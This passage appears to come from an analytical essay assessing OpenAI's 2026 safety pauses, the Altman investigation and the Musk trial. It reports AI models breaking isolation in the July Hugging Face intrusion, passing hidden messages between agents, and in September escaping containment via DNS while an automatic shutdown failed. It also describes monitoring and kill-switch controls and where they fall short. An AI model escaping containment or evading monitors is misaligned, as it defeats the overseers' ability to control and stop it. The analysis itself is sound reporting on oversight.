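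### Memos, notes and a diary

Much of this account became public on 6 April 2026, when The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz worked on it for a year and a half and interviewed more than 100 people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Their main documents were Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI.

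Sutskever and Amodei both had reasons to criticize Altman harshly. Sutskever was trying to persuade the board to dismiss him, and both men later founded competing companies. But Amodei wrote "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" in private notes, before he had a company to promote.

The memos and notes accuse Altman mainly of deceiving his colleagues. Someone who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe may still mislead people, perhaps because he is sure that he should be the one to prevent it. The documents are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's promises were unreliable than that its warnings were insincere.

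Altman's remarks to the magazine are more relevant to his attitude after 2024. He said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and promised that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One confused representative's answer is poor evidence of what researchers were doing, and OpenAI did have people working on alignment. But the representative did not recognize the subject in 2026, three years after the company had given human extinction as the reason for a team.

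Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post after the alleged arson attack on his home. According to The Decoder, he accepted some of the criticism of his character, including that he had been "conflict-averse, which has caused great pain for me and OpenAI", and said he was proud of resisting Musk's attempt to take control.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial three weeks after the article. His side used entries from Brockman's private diary as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to turn the nonprofit into a business while letting Musk believe otherwise. OpenAI said Musk had taken the entries out of context. A diary is better evidence of motive than a press release because it isn't written to impress anyone. But Musk's lawyers chose the passages to win a case, just as OpenAI had earlier chosen which emails to publish.

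The diary entries are also about money and the company's structure. Even if they proved that Brockman wanted to be rich, he could also have feared what OpenAI was building. The 2017 email in which he and Sutskever resisted Musk's control and his later "moral high ground" memo mix ambition with apparent conviction.

The trial also raised questions about Musk's motives. Jurors heard that he had called an OpenAI employee a "jackass" for questioning how fast he wanted to move. Musk had funded the company partly because he feared AI, but he reacted with contempt when someone raised the same fear about his own plans. The employee took a small risk by challenging a billionaire who had been the company's largest donor.

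The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't support either side's account of OpenAI's motives.

### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2024, Amodei, Sutskever and Leike had all left OpenAI, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman was still on the board. OpenAI made its largest known sacrifices for safety in 2026, though only after its models had broken into other organizations' systems. If safety had depended entirely on that faction, OpenAI should have sacrificed even less after these departures.

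#### July and August

The Hugging Face intrusion began inside OpenAI, during a test of its models' hacking skills. The models wrote files to an internal service that distributes software components, and used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They also reached the internet through this service. The service became unstable and failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services.

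OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's own systems were under attack, and almost any company would have done the same in that position.

OpenAI's next decision is better evidence. On 7 August the company told a reporter that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was following its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous abilities that requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the critical level, even if the company has no plan to release it.

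OpenAI had therefore made a promise before it knew how much it would have to give up, and it kept the promise when that turned out to be a lot. It could have avoided doing so, because the framework lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, and OpenAI had written the rules and could change them.

A critic will notice that giving the story to a news site is also a good way to advertise. OpenAI told the world that it had built something alarmingly powerful, as it did when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. But it gave up something different this time, because it withheld GPT-2 after finishing it, whereas with Astra it interrupted work on a flagship product that it still needed to complete.

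On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued.

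OpenAI did give a figure for monitoring. Checking what its models were doing used about 20% as much compute as the models themselves. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute for such work would have to run its models about a sixth less to pay for this. (The figure happens to match the Superalignment pledge, but that pledge was for research on future systems, and this money goes on watching current ones.)

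Until July, OpenAI avoided part of that expense. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the changes were not simply a reaction to the intrusion, and its concern about Astra supports that. But if OpenAI had been willing to pay for full monitoring, it could have done so before its models attacked anyone.

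#### The September halt

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

On 20 September a different model, which was training internally on search tasks, found a gap in its isolation and used DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

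A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggered an alert about a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model that reaches the internet from a sealed environment has presumably crossed such a boundary, and stopping it took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The harm was slight, since the model had only asked a chatbot for help. But OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the run in which the model had escaped, and planned to start again with more alignment work. Eleven days is a long stoppage for an incident that hurt nobody, so it is better evidence of caution than the emergency measures of July.

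How much of the halt was for public show depends partly on when it began. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came after that disclosure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI later said the halt had begun on 20 September. If that is right, OpenAI stopped before the bad publicity, though the Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face breach.

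The White House was not demanding a halt, and President Trump said that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability and suspended training it did not consider essential, so OpenAI was losing less ground than if it had stopped alone. ChatGPT and the paid API kept running throughout, so OpenAI continued to earn money from customers.

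#### The containment rules

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out the rules it had since adopted. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and uses teams of its strongest models to test whether they can break out. A central system called the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. If the Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research stop too.

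The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In September, most of the delay came before that, because the automatic stop had failed and people took hours to act. OpenAI has now set up a stop that triggers automatically when an internet connection is detected, which, if it works, addresses the failure more directly.

The strictest rules also apply only at the research stage. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on it relies more on alignment and monitoring. However, it concedes that at the research stage it cannot yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. A safety review is supposed to establish that the model is ready for ordinary work.

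The new rules will slow some research for as long as they last, so they will cost more than a short pause, though they may also save money by preventing another intrusion. OpenAI still ended up near the front of the field. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked its GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models on 17 November.

| Cost OpenAI accepted in 2026 | What pushed it to accept | Kind of cost |
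|---|---|---|
| Stopping tool-using models in research clusters (July) | Its models were attacking its own and other companies' systems | Forced |
| Slowing Astra (August) | Its own framework, a month after the intrusion | Partly reputational, partly chosen |
| Holding back its largest training run (August) | Its wish for more evidence of alignment; no outside order | Mostly chosen, under heavy scrutiny |
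| Monitoring at about 20% extra compute | A gap that the intrusion had exposed | Forced to begin with; the extent was chosen |
| Halting frontier training (20 September to 1 October) | Failed containment, with a Senate investigation under way | The repair was forced; the breadth and length were partly chosen |
| Abandoning the run that escaped | Doubts about how the model had learned to behave | Mostly chosen |
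| Training without the internet (by November) | Two escapes in three months | Partly forced; a cost that continues |

People who think OpenAI cares mainly about its image would count several of these costs as reputational rather than chosen. This is reasonable, because a third escape could have been disastrous for a company preparing to go public. But a company concerned only with appearances had cheaper options in September, such as fixing the gap, announcing the repair and letting the run continue.

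### Asking everyone to slow down

In September Altman also supported Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than pausing alone. If all the leading companies slow down together, none loses its place, and all may save money on computers. An insincere company could therefore favour such an agreement, especially if it was already ahead.

Speaking in favour of a slowdown carried a legal risk. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors and would leave customers with worse products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

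Critics such as Marx suspect that companies talk about danger to attract money, while the subscribers claim in their lawsuit that the same companies used such talk to justify holding their products back. The public statements alone don't give either claim much support. Two executives can call for the same thing because they hold the same view, and proving an illegal agreement normally takes evidence that they coordinated.

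The suit is weak evidence of why leaders made their statements if they hadn't expected trouble from them. What they said afterwards is more informative. Ten days after the subscribers sued, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it backed "collective action among frontier labs" together with government intervention to keep safety in step with ability. OpenAI had not dropped the subject, but it was already preparing such documents for itself, so the requirement would have added less to its own costs than to those of a competitor starting from nothing. It also postponed its detailed proposals on pace.

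Axios reported on 24 November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. These fears are hard to explain as advertising because they were private and concerned products the companies hoped to sell. However, an outsider cannot tell how many employees shared them.

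Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would cost OpenAI sales, but the company could still use the models to speed up its own research, so it would fall less far behind its competitors than it might seem. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, but it did not commit to stopping.
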